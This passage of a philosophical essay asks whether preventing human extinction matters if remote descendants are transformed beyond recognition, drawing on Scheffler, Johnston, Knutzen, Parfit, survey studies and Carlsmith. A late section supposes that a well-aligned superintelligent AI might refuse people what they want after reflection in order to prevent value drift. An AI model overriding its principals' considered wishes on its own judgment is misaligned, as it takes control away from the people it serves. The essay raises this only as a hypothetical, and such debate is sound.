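Premise (2) implies that *w* is zero or very close to it. The pessimist's case for prevention is then about 99 per cent weaker than that of an optimist who thinks the descendants' lives are as good as ours. A reduction that large could change which causes deserve money first. But the remaining 1 per cent is still worth a whole century of life for people like us, and only descendants whose existence is worse than nothing could cancel it.

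To get from indifference about descendants to indifference about extinction, the pessimist would therefore also need to claim that the descendants' lives will be bad on balance. They would only need to be slightly bad in this example, because the descendants' era lasts a hundred times as long as ours. If it lasted a thousand times as long, a *w* of −0.001 would cancel the case for preventing extinction. Since nobody knows what those lives will be like, *w* has to be an average over the possibilities. If there is a one in twenty chance that each of their centuries is as bad as ours are good, and their centuries otherwise have zero value, *w* is −0.05. If there is also a one in ten chance that their centuries are as good as ours, *w* becomes +0.05. Changes in anatomy or customs give us no particular reason to expect the bad outcomes to outweigh the good ones.

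The example also assumes that humanity faces no risk of extinction after this century. If we add a 1 per cent risk in every later century, the human period is worth about 63 and the descendants' period only about 36*w*, because humanity may well die out before then. A one-point cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.63 + 0.36*w*. Prevention would lose its value only if the descendants' centuries were at least about 1.7 times as bad as ours are good. The more dangerous the future is, the less the case for prevention depends on what our remote descendants will be like.

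These sums all assume that value adds up over time, which Lenman denies. The assumption is also troubling because, as Clifton notes, a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. In the example, 10,000 centuries worth 0.05 each add up to 500, five times the total for the 100 centuries of present human life. Many people would prefer the 100 good centuries to the 10,000 dreary ones, perhaps rightly.

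But it is risky to stop counting good future lives while still counting wretched ones. Handfield takes theories that welcome new lives and theories that don't to agree that wretched lives make the world worse. If good lives don't also make it better, then any future with some wretched lives in it counts as a loss, however many happy people live alongside them. That would be an argument against letting humanity continue even if our descendants never changed. Someone who follows Lenman and refuses to add up the value of future lives at all avoids this result, but can't use such totals to argue for or against preventing extinction. Frick's reason for protecting humanity would remain, since it doesn't depend on a total.

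## Why would people care about descendants who are unlike them?

Lenman thinks it makes no impersonal difference when humanity ends, but that people can still reasonably want others to come after them. They can want this without adding up future happiness, but the wish depends on some tie between the living and those who follow, such as memory, shared values or unfinished work. A pessimist can ask whether that tie would survive humanity's transformation. The hardest case is a posthuman who descends from people alive today but has never heard of them and would have no interest in learning about them.

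### Thirty days after your death

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan and that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler (2012) uses this case in *The Afterlife* to investigate how much we rely on other people living on after us, which is all he means by an "afterlife". He expects most of us would be dismayed, partly because everyone we loved would die. He expects few of us would be indifferent because we wouldn't be there to see the asteroid, or would respond by weighing the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and oppression.

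Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worthwhile. Cancer research might not, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help patients only briefly. Much political reform, construction and environmental work would seem less worthwhile for similar reasons, and people would probably be less keen to have children. Scheffler is less sure about artists and historians, who would keep an audience for a while. Cancer researchers today work cheerfully on cures they don't expect to live to see, so the prospect of their own deaths doesn't make the work seem pointless to them, as the prospect of everyone else's would. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

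In Scheffler's second case, everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, and the last people grow old with nobody to follow them. In the novel, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex and art. Since nobody dies early, their despair must come from the absence of later generations. This is a novelist's guess, though, and some people would surely keep up activities such as gardening. Scheffler admits that conjectures about how we would react to such things may be unreliable.

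Even if most people did despair, they might be making a mistake. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the published lectures in Boston Review, describes how Scheffler tries to show that they wouldn't be. Suppose an all-powerful being offers the infertile world a choice between getting humanity's future back and taking a drug that makes everyone falsely believe it is back. Either would restore people's enthusiasm, but Scheffler expects us to think the drug a much worse solution, because people who took it would be wrong to think their work was worthwhile. If so, we already believe that some of what we do is worthwhile only if humanity really has a future.

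### Which descendants would do?

How much reason people have to care about such descendants depends on what they are working on. A cure for cancer would be useless to uploaded minds, which can't get cancer. Mathematicians have much less to fear from transformation, since a proof could interest almost any kind of mind.

Scheffler also thinks people want a personal connection to the future. If people who know and care about us will outlive us, the future seems more like a party we had to leave early and less like "a gathering of strangers". Members of a nation or a tradition can feel a similar connection to members they will never meet, and can see themselves as looking after values that will later belong to others. Scheffler avoids making children central to this argument because friends and fellow members of a community can also provide the connection.

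This attachment can therefore extend to descendants with very different bodies, but only if their minds are enough like ours. A posthuman who plays in a brass band and argues about fairness might be a satisfactory successor, while one who neither knows nor cares about anything we value would be a stranger. Knutzen points out that Scheffler's account gives no importance to cultural change for its own sake, so each generation might as well hope that its culture will stay the same forever. That is a little too strong, because Scheffler thinks people keep traditions alive by extending them, but even a creative extension has to preserve some of the original tradition.

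The pessimist can therefore say that Scheffler gives us little reason to care about people a million years from now. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought Scheffler had mostly found a self-regarding reason to want humanity to have a future, since without one we would lose the motivation to live good lives ourselves. Johnston adds that a few more generations after our deaths might be enough to preserve that motivation.

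That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to protect the distant future. But it does little to support the pessimist's claim that there is no point in preventing a catastrophe *this century*. The catastrophe would prevent the next few generations from living, and unless transformation comes very quickly, they will be much like us. A teacher who hopes her pupils will pass on the songs she taught them has no reason to give up that hope just because nobody will sing in a million years.

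### A Ponzi scheme

Johnston's main objection is that if our lives depend on later generations for their value, the last generation's lives will have no value, and so neither will the lives of anyone before them. He begins by arguing that Scheffler should require more than that later people exist. Johnston would be at least as demoralised by a future in which everybody did nothing but take part in reality shows, or served as docile food for aliens, as by no future at all. So it seems that later people must live worthwhile lives if they are to make ours worthwhile.

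But there will be a last generation. Nobody will follow them, so on this view their lives can't be worthwhile. Then their parents' lives can't be either, because no worthwhile lives come after them, and the same goes for everyone before them. Only an endless succession of generations could give anyone a worthwhile life. Johnston compares this dependence on later generations to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones and collapses when new investors stop joining.

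Johnston rejects the requirement of an infinite future because it implies that no human life has ever been worthwhile, and would imply this even if humans never changed. If the requirement were true, delaying extinction would achieve nothing, which would support premise (3). But many joys, such as eating, dancing, talking with friends and raising children, don't depend on what happens later. It is also worthwhile to help people who are in distress now.

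The regress makes every generation's life worthless only if lives get all their value from later generations. A little value of their own is enough to prevent this. Suppose the value of each generation's life is 1, from things like dinner and friendship, plus half the value of the next generation's. The last generation's life is then worth 1, the one before it 1.5, the one before that 1.75, and earlier ones approach 2. If we replace the 1 with 0, every generation's life is worth nothing, however many generations there are.

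Cancer research shows how dependence on the future can end with the people who benefit. Researchers need later patients, but those patients' recovery can be good even if they do no research and have no worthwhile successors. A woman who gets another twenty years with her family has benefited even if humanity ends soon after she dies. Scheffler's examples mostly fit this pattern. He says that many activities would matter less without a future, and allows that those aimed at comfort and pleasure might be affected least. His suggestion that the very idea of things mattering is secure only if humanity has a future is harder to defend.

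This reply to Johnston does weaken Scheffler's case for preventing extinction, because the more value our lives have in themselves, the less we lose if nobody follows us. Johnston also doubts that the existence of future strangers could matter more to us than the survival of people we love. Our lives depend on the Big Bang too, and nobody cherishes it more than they cherish their children. Scheffler anticipates a similar objection about oxygen, and answers that we also care about the continuation of human life for its own sake. But the optimist can leave open which matters more, because it is enough that living people would lose something important if they were the last.

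### Someone to think of us

Lenman claims, more modestly, that people want successors who will think about them and their work, much as many people want children so that they can leave behind something they value. This wish can be central to a good life, but he doesn't suggest that life would be pointless without it. He also thinks it can go wrong, as when people have children regardless of how badly those children are likely to suffer, and that it should be set aside if the successors would have terrible lives.

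For Lenman's purposes, our successors have to remember us and take some interest in us, whatever they are made of. Digital minds with perfect archives might remember ordinary people of this century far better than we remember ordinary people of the sixteenth. But an archive that nobody opened would not be enough, nor would a posthuman who could look us up but never wanted to.

For most of us, this kind of legacy will end when we are forgotten, long before humanity evolves beyond recognition. Few people can name their great-great-grandparents, and hardly anyone can say what those people were like. Scheffler accepts that everyone who remembers us will soon die too, but he doesn't think this makes it irrational to want to be remembered for a while. If he is right, this wish gives people a reason to hope that humanity survives for several more generations, and the pessimist's remarks about the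 distant future don't weaken that reason.

The greater weakness is that not everybody has this wish. Lenman defends it as reasonable but doesn't claim that everyone must have it. A pessimist who is content to be forgotten may have no reason of this kind to prevent extinction, except concern for people who do want to be remembered.

### What the dead gave up

Past people's sacrifices could give even that pessimist a reason. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard address people who think an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even if everyone alive freely agreed to let humanity die out, the dead would have a complaint, because extinction would waste some of what they gave up for posterity.

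In Kaczmarek and Beard's central example, a man named Jeff will die without a liver transplant. A stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, although this will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting what Michael gave up. Kaczmarek and Beard think we would wrong our ancestors in a similar way if we threw away what they made possible.

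Finneron-Burns criticises this argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). In one of her examples, a donor gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they renovate their kitchen instead. She denies that they have betrayed the donor's trust, because they never agreed to spend the money on college. Likewise, we never made any agreement with our ancestors.

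Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that this kind of trust doesn't require an agreement. The donor expects the neighbours to respond to the moral reasons that the gift creates. The neighbours may have a good enough excuse for choosing the kitchen, but they still had some reason to choose the college fund. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so we never finish repaying it. How much we must do depends partly on the cost to us, and nobody can oblige us to give up more than they gave up themselves.

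Finneron-Burns also criticises Kaczmarek and Beard for assuming that people benefit from being brought into existence. They answer with the example of people who helped prevent a nuclear war, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been such a war. It is therefore hard to say that preventing it made them better off, yet it seems right for them to be grateful. This reply is good but not decisive, because people may also feel grateful for something that was good for the world but not for them in particular.

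This argument can hold under far more change than Scheffler's or Lenman's. Kaczmarek and Beard say that the trust concerns moral reasons, not the benefactor's "wishes, dreams and hopes". If so, future generations don't owe it to a soldier who died for them to keep his religion or put flowers on his grave. It matters that they exist and have good lives. People benefit from the eradication of smallpox without knowing who eradicated it, and a posthuman who had never heard of us could benefit from our efforts in the same way.

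How far the debt extends is less clear. Many people who made sacrifices were thinking of their children or their country, and later generations have already enjoyed much of what those people hoped for. Knutzen doubts that the past gives us any reason to prevent extinction. But if sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, each further century of good lives can make them somewhat more so, even if those living the lives are eventually no longer human.

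### Passing the baton

Knutzen's own argument concerns the future of important work, which extinction would leave undone. Knutzen compares it to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they share in the victory if their team wins. Similarly, a nineteenth-century chemist who measured the weights of the elements could share in discoveries that nobody has made yet.

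The comparison fits only projects that have a goal. Knutzen's example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so we can ask how much progress it has made. Art may have no such goal. Picasso reportedly said, on leaving the painted cave at Lascaux, that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We may want people to go on making art, but it is hard to see what it would mean to finish it. Knutzen calls the value of carrying on a project "perpetuation-value" and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal "progress-value". Scheffler's argument relies mostly on perpetuation-value, while Knutzen's relies on progress-value.

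Transformation could be an advantage here. Knutzen says there may be limits to what finite minds like ours can comprehend. If so, humanity as it is now might never complete its science, and posthumans with better minds might get further. Knutzen writes about future *human beings* continuing the work, but the argument doesn't seem to require human anatomy. It also doesn't require later contributors to remember earlier ones, since schoolchildren use zero without knowing who invented it.

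However, posthumans would continue our scientific work only if they built on our results. If they lost all our results and began again, they would be starting a separate project, and if they had no curiosity, they wouldn't do science at all. They could continue our physics without caring about us, but not without caring about physics, even if they honored the memory of our physicists.

Knutzen argues that the long history of science wouldn't be pointless even if it didn't improve anyone's life, because understanding nature is a worthwhile goal and people can find meaning in contributing to it. Knutzen contrasts science with a pointless project in which people hold lights in a chain that forms a beautiful pattern from space, where nobody will ever see it. As Knutzen recognises, this argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that only welfare counts. But many people would be glad to hear that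 physicists will eventually find a single theory of all the forces, even without knowing how happy those physicists will be.

Progress-value also avoids Johnston's regress, because a finished project doesn't need further generations to continue it. The drawback is that if early humans had never begun any projects, there would have been no such reason to save them. Knutzen accepts this, and says unfinished work is only one of the reasons why extinction would be bad.

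### When only descent is left

Even if our remote descendants don't remember us, share none of our values and have dropped all our projects, they will still be our descendants. Some people may care about that for its own sake, but Scheffler's argument doesn't rely on it, and descent alone wouldn't be much of a legacy. A composer, for example, might reasonably prefer having unrelated people play her music to having her own descendants burn the manuscripts.

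Most people would be sorry to learn that a great-great-grandchild who will never meet them or hear their name is going to die at the age of six. Part of the reason is that the child is family, but the greater part is surely that the child will lose a life. We may care in the same way about the life of a posthuman who is indifferent to us. If its life is good, we can be glad of it without seeing it as our legacy. Cholbi defends this kind of hope against Scheffler. Someone who rejects both this hope and the debt to past people may have only ancestry left as a reason to care, and the pessimist has good grounds to doubt that ancestry alone is worth much.

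### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars to test how much weight ordinary people give to the loss of later generations. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers classed people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

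The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. In a fourth, they told participants that any survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

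| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) |
| Zebras die | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) |
| People become sterile | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) |

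Parfit was therefore right that most people don't share his view, at least when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder roughly doubled the proportion who found extinction uniquely bad, and the promise of utopia more than tripled it. The further rise with utopia suggests that people also care how good later lives would be. Some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about how to answer, but that explains the further rise less convincingly.

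The researchers found much the same effect in 196 Oxford students. The proportion who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 37 per cent with no further information to 77 per cent with the promise of utopia. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 per cent judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

The sterility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world. It doubled the proportion among the British, but the smaller increase among the Americans narrowly missed statistical significance. In both countries, most people still saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent becoming sterile. That is some evidence against the idea that people regard the end of all later generations as a uniquely bad disaster. The participants judged how bad the outcomes were, not whether they would lose interest in their work,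 so the results don't test Scheffler's claim directly. Mass sterility would also be a personal tragedy for many people who want children.

More recent surveys have asked people *why* extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 69 per cent of 185 Americans and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten in either country thought it would be good. The reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress is close to Knutzen's concern, although participants may have been thinking of past achievements as well as future ones.

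People can care about extinction without making it their top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked another 251 Americans to rank eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers suggest several explanations that they didn't test. One is that some people may think extinction is inevitable, and that reducing the risk for a while therefore makes no real difference in the long run. If so, premise (3) has some support outside philosophy.

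Neither team's main questions mention altered or artificial descendants. In the utopia version, Schubert and colleagues told participants that *people* would be much happier than today, so most participants probably imagined people like themselves. Coleman and colleagues told the 251 Americans that extinction meant "no human being will ever live anymore", which would also be true if humans had slowly turned into something else. A survey of philosophers announced by Daily Nous comes closer to the pessimist's question, since its organisers wanted to know what difference it would make if a new species of humans replaced us.

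## Can concern for the future reach across many small changes?

A posthuman born in a million years will probably have parents, or makers, who care about it. Someone will have cared about them too, and so on back to children who are alive now. An optimist can answer doubts about strange descendants by arguing that we care about our children, they will care about theirs, and so our concern reaches every later generation, however different from us.

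As it stands, this argument is invalid. A man may love his daughter, and she may love her drum teacher, while the man has no feelings about the teacher. But people who love someone usually want what matters to that person to go well, so the father has some reason to hope the teacher thrives, if only for his daughter's sake. Reasons like this can pass along a series of people, though they may weaken on the way. Suppose every parent gives a child's concerns half the weight that the child gives them. The concern then halves with each generation and falls below a thousandth of its original strength after ten, so the optimist needs a reason that lasts over more generations.

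### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit described the same problem within a single life using two ideas, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. As Gustafsson and Kosonen explain in *Prudential Longtermism*, connectedness is a direct link between a person at one time and a person at another, as when the later one remembers what the earlier one experienced. Continuity is an overlapping series of such links. A woman of ninety may remember being sixty. At sixty she remembered being thirty, and at thirty she remembered being five. If at ninety she remembers nothing about being five, memory no longer links her directly to the child, but she is still continuous with the child through the overlapping memories.

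Continuity always passes along a chain of stages, but connectedness may not. If one stage is continuous with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is continuous with the third, because the two series join into one. Connectedness can fail to pass along because each pair of neighbouring stages may share different things. For example, grandparents might hand down a religion and a language. Their children keep the language, drop the religion and take up football, and the grandchildren keep only the football. The grandchildren then share nothing with their grandparents, even though each generation shares something with the one before.

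An optimist who says that concern reaches any descendant therefore relies on continuity. If continuity is all that matters, people in a million years should matter to us as much as our own children do, however much they have changed. If connectedness is what matters, they may hardly matter. Gustafsson and Kosonen observe that both Parfit and the philosopher David Lewis waver on which of the two to emphasise.

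An intermediate position starts from Parfit's (1973) argument in *Later selves and moral principles* that connections come in degrees. A chain of them can therefore be strong or weak. Gustafsson and Kosonen measure a direct connection by the share of the earlier stage's psychology that the later stage remembers or still has, and find it compelling to measure a chain by multiplying the strengths of its links. They apply this to people who might one day live for a very long time as computer simulations, but the same calculation works for generations. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of the last one's values, the share left after *n* generations is 0.99^*n*. That is about 37 per cent after 100 generations and 0.004 per cent after 1,000, even though each generation gives up only a hundredth of its parents' values.

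| Share of values each generation keeps | Left after 10 generations | Left after 100 | Left after 1,000 | Total weight of all later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically nothing | 9 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 999 |

In the last column, we care about each generation in proportion to the share of our values that it keeps. If a share *w* survives each step, the weights add up to *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 99 per cent, an endless series of generations counts as much as 99 generations exactly like us, or about 2,000 years at twenty years per generation. Gustafsson and Kosonen find the same kind of limit for a simulated person who forgets a little every year. That person would have to retain 99.9999 per cent of their psychology each year for the years after the first hundred to count 10,000 times as much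 as the first hundred.

The pessimist is right that someone who cares about descendants only as far as they resemble us has little reason to care about the year one million. But even to that person, preventing extinction is worth as much as 99 generations counted at full weight, and 63 per cent of that value comes from the first hundred generations. The weight given to later generations falls because values are lost, not because time passes, so it would stop falling if people's values stopped changing.

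The calculation also probably exaggerates the loss, because it treats every value as equally likely to disappear at each step. Some values are much more secure than others. For example, a biological lineage whose members stopped caring for their young would soon die out. If a tenth of our values never changed and the rest faded at 1 per cent per generation, about a tenth would remain after 1,000 generations. The optimist could then reasonably argue that it matters which values survived.

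Values can also come back after they have been lost. In Gustafsson and Kosonen's formula, the strength of continuity between two stages depends on the strongest route between them, which may be a direct link that skips the stages in between. Books make such links possible between generations. Few people in medieval Europe knew the poem in which Lucretius set out Epicurus' philosophy, and people of that time would have rejected nearly all of it. But Renaissance readers took up its ideas after a book hunter found a copy in 1417.

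### Would you want to live for 900 years?

Two philosophers had a similar argument about very long lives in the journal *Bioethics* in 2002. Philosophers have long worried that if a person's identity over time consists only in links such as memory, people have no real reason to look after their own future. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, mentions that Joseph Butler raised this worry against John Locke's view. Philosophers often discuss it using the example of Methuselah, who lived for 969 years according to the Bible. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, called Methuselah's case more important than the puzzle of a person who divides in two.

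Walter Glannon argues in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002) that we have a reason not to extend human life far beyond its present length, because doing so would severely weaken the connections between mental states that look back to the past and those that look ahead. These connections are the psychological basis both for being the same person and for prudential concern, which is concern for one's own future good. On this view, a man who takes a drug that lets him live for 900 years would be keeping his body alive for someone he has little reason to care about. Glannon also thinks that longer lives might make life worse for everyone.

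John Harris disagreed. In *A Response to Walter Glannon* (2002), he says that he himself would be quite happy to try a few million years and see how it goes. *Intimations of Immortality* (2002), his lecture on the ethics of life extension, gives a fuller argument. He first doubts that people would forget so completely, since photographs, recordings and equally old friends could fill many of the gaps. He then imagines a Methuselah who does, with three successive identities, A, B and C, where C remembers nothing of A's life. A still wants to become B, who will remember being A, and B wants to become C. A may want to be B partly because B will have C's life to look forward to. Each stage therefore has a reason to want the next, however many there are.

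Harris extends the point to families. He has a strong interest in how his children and grandchildren fare, although they are plainly different people from him, and he thinks he has good reason to care about his great-great-grandchildren too. If Methuselah's later selves are also different people, Methuselah can care about them in the same way.

An optimist who used this argument would be reasoning in a circle. Harris starts from our concern for descendants and infers that concern for distant later selves makes sense, so arguing back from later selves to descendants assumes what the pessimist denies. Harris's examples also involve descendants who are far too near for the problem with long chains to arise. A great-great-grandchild is four generations away and would still have 96 per cent of our values if each generation kept 99 per cent.

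Another difference between persons and generations helps the optimist. Glannon's argument is about self-interest, which may depend on the later person being *me*. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* shows that this can be a problem for people who hope to become posthuman themselves. They usually want this for a reason that assumes their personal survival matters. But they usually believe it is possible because they think a person is just a physical or psychological pattern, and Parfit argued that on that view personal survival isn't what matters. A mother who hopes her descendants will become posthuman avoids the dilemma, because she doesn't expect to be any of them.

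Another difference helps the pessimist. If B doesn't become C, B dies, so B will nearly always want the next stage. The members of a generation die whether or not another generation follows, and many people are content to have no children. It is therefore less certain that each generation has reason to want the next than that each stage of Methuselah does. For people without children, having such a reason depends on the sort of interest in successors that Scheffler and Lenman describe.

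Makoff and Read would bring the two cases closer together. They argue that we should think of future generations as "who we will become", rather than as a separate group living somewhere else in time. Earlier generations turn into later ones and create the conditions in which they live. So Makoff and Read think our relations with future generations are better understood as care than as justice, which they associate with contracts and with dividing things up among contemporaries. This describes our relations with the next few generations well, since we feed and teach them. It is much more doubtful for a posthuman in a million years, because the pessimist denies that there is a "we" who will become it.

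Harris's argument is still useful even if A doesn't care about C, because at every stage somebody has a reason to keep humanity going. People today can want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of the next few generations, and people in 50,000 years can want the same for the sake of theirs. Glannon's view doesn't support the pessimist either. Even if a man has no self-interested reason to want to be alive at 900, he still has good reason to avoid being killed at forty.

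This doesn't give the far future any weight in decisions made now. If each generation has reason to care only about the next few, people today have reason to keep the series going but no reason to count the millions of years that might follow. An optimist who wants to claim, as Parfit did, that extinction would be far worse than any disaster with survivors will need another argument for that difference.

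### Duties to people with other ideals

Concern for future people may fade with distance more than duty to them does, but duty may fade too. Martin Golding's *Obligations to Future Generations* (*The Monist*, 1972) is one of the early philosophical discussions of what we owe to people not yet born. According to *Justice and Future Generations*, Golding holds that we have obligations to future generations because, and only to the extent that, they are members of our moral community. Obligation would then be a matter of degree, as connectedness is. Every generation may belong to the same moral community as its neighbours, but remote descendants whose ideals we don't share would belong to ours only slightly, if at all, and we would owe them correspondingly little.

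*Justice and Future Generations* objects that this is an odd and undesirable form of relativism. If duties depended on shared ideals, we would have less reason to protect people from our radioactive waste once they had given up democracy or come to find our art ridiculous. Harris says we have as much moral reason to keep a poison out of the water if it will kill people in a hundred years as if it will kill our contemporaries. It is hard to believe that the victims' opinions would change this.

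But a poison harms people who will exist, whereas extinction prevents future people from existing. Harris accepts that choosing not to produce any future people harms nobody. He wants new generations for other reasons, such as the pleasures of bringing up children and the value of fresh ideas, and he is happy for them to include a new kind of person, whether evolved or created by genetic modification. So rejecting Golding's limit on our duties does not show that we have a duty to make sure remote generations exist.

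A chain of duties can extend our concern a little further. We owe the children alive today a decent start in life, and they will owe the same to their own children. If we leave them a ruined world, they will be unable to do their duty without giving up a decent life themselves, and so we wrong *them*, whatever we owe to people who don't exist yet. Because each generation's duty includes enabling the next to do its own, the reasoning extends indefinitely, and it doesn't depend on whether our distant descendants will share our ideals. A catastrophe that killed today's children would violate our duty to them, but if everybody peacefully decided against having children, humanity would end without anyone having failed in a duty to a child.

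### When every step looks right

A long chain of changes could also lead to values that almost nobody at the start could accept, though most people at each step might approve of the next change after careful thought. Some people who think about AI alignment worry that this could happen even if alignment succeeds. Suppose very capable AI systems do what humans want, and genetic engineering, drugs, brain implants and highly persuasive media make it easy to change what humans want. The systems help people alter themselves, the altered people have new wishes, and the systems then help with those.

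An invented case shows how this might happen. One generation edits its children to be less prone to violent rage, and few people object. The next removes jealousy, which has ruined many marriages. The third generation sees that grief is now the worst pain most people suffer, and reduces it to mild regret. The fourth hardly grieves, so it sees little point in the intense attachments that used to cause grief, and weakens those too. After a few more rounds, people are calm, healthy and contented, and wouldn't much mind if their children died. Each generation had a reason for its change, but parents in the first would be appalled by the last.

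Approval, like connectedness, isn't transitive. The first generation may approve of the second's values, and the second of the third's, without the first approving of the third's. So an optimist can't show that the end of the series is good by showing that each generation approved of the next one's values.

Small changes can take values a long way even if they have no overall direction. A fashion that varies along a single scale, such as skirt length, often returns to where it was. Values can vary in an enormous number of ways at once, so a random path through them rarely returns to its starting point. Random change is still slower than a steady trend. After 10,000 equal steps in random directions, the typical distance from the start is about 100 steps, compared with 10,000 if every step went the same way.

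One reply is that a well-aligned superintelligent system would anticipate this and would not treat each generation's current wishes as final. That might work, but the system would sometimes have to refuse people what they still wanted after reflection, because their ancestors would have objected. Another reply is that many apparent changes in values only correct mistakes about facts. A woman who despised foreigners until she met some may always have cared about decent people and not known that foreigners were among them. This is true of many changes that we now regard as progress, but it doesn't cover the loss of grief, where nobody was mistaken about any fact.

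Freezing today's values would prevent the drift but also preserve today's errors. The drift is less dangerous if humanity spreads to many worlds that change in different ways, since anything we would be sorry to lose might survive on at least one of them.

### Is drift better when our own descendants do it?

Hanson expects human values to change enormously even without AI, and he thinks this should make people less afraid of AI. If our descendants will have values alien to us, it seems arbitrary to dread alien values only in machines. Hanson also claims that AI systems will turn out fairly similar to us, which Carlsmith thinks needs more argument. Carlsmith takes the claim about human descendants more seriously, though he suspects Hanson exaggerates how different they will be.

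Carlsmith supposes that Hanson is right about the facts, and that human values drift, even without AI, until our descendants are like a machine that wants only to make paperclips and the world they build is worthless to us even when we fully understand it. Carlsmith argues that this would give anyone who wants the future to have value a reason to want more influence over human values, and hardly a reason to worry less about machines. A worthless world would be no better because our descendants had made it, so drift that went this far should trouble us as much as alien values would. This counts against any optimist who thinks an unbroken line of parents and children is enough to make the future valuable.

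Yet Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about trying to control the values of later people. Most of us are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't control ours. In *To Beat Aliens, We Must Become Aliens*, Hanson reports online polls in which people thought, by two to one, that foragers would have wanted to prevent farming societies and farmers would have wanted to prevent industrial ones.

Carlsmith argues that our being glad the Greeks left our values alone is not a good test. Almost anyone is glad that the process that produced them didn't produce someone with different values. If we created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. He would start by asking whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be content to have left our values alone. They might be, if good arguments could have changed Aristotle's mind about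 slavery. But Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should still copy their restraint, then we are being told to accept a future that would horrify us on reflection too, and Carlsmith can't see why that would be good.

He also denies that influencing future values must involve brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. This doesn't tamper with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Parents who raise a child to be kind are influencing someone who already exists, but few people would call that brainwashing either.

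### Reflection, competition and fashion

If neither descent nor step-by-step approval makes a change acceptable, there must be some other reason why abolishing slavery was acceptable and losing grief would not be. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. AI designers could therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by hindering legitimate ones.

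Carlsmith's discussion suggests looking at how a change comes about. Some people give up a belief because they heard a good argument against it or met the people it harms. Competition can change values without any argument. For example, firms whose employees never take holidays might drive out their competitors, and their workers' children might grow up thinking that rest is shameful. Values can also change through fashion, with people copying one another even when there is no argument or advantage, and a generation later nobody remembers why the values changed.

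The cause of a change is useful but inconclusive evidence about whether it was an improvement. Literacy spread partly because it gave states and merchants an advantage over their rivals, and most people who couldn't read would surely have been pleased that their grandchildren could. The invented families who got rid of grief, by contrast, thought carefully about every step. Asking people at the beginning what they think of the end, with as much explanation as they need, is safer than relying on each generation's opinion of the next.

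A change may be drastic and still pass this test. Leon Kass, who chaired an American presidential council on bioethics, objected to immortality because immortals would not be like us at all. He thought that to want immortality is to want a great good only on condition of becoming someone else. Harris replies with the case of a person disabled from birth, for example by blindness, for whom a cure becomes available in midlife. The cure would change her life so much that in a sense she would become a different person, but she has every reason to want it and can see that before she is cured. If posthumans were related to us as the cured woman is to her earlier self, the pessimist could not point to any loss.

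The test is hardest to apply to very distant ways of life, where we need it most. Someone might have to live that way for years to understand it, and by then they would no longer be an ordinary member of the generation whose verdict we wanted. An ancient Athenian who had spent two decades in modern Toronto might approve of it because he had learned something or because he had come to think like a Torontonian, and there may be no exact way to tell which.

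The pessimist can fairly say that some futures would fail any reasonable version of the test, and the one in which descendants feel no grief might be among them. But the parents who gave up violent rage lived good lives long before that, and so did their children. If people in the first generation learned where the series was heading, they would have good reason to argue against the later edits, but they would still have reason to care if a plague killed their children.

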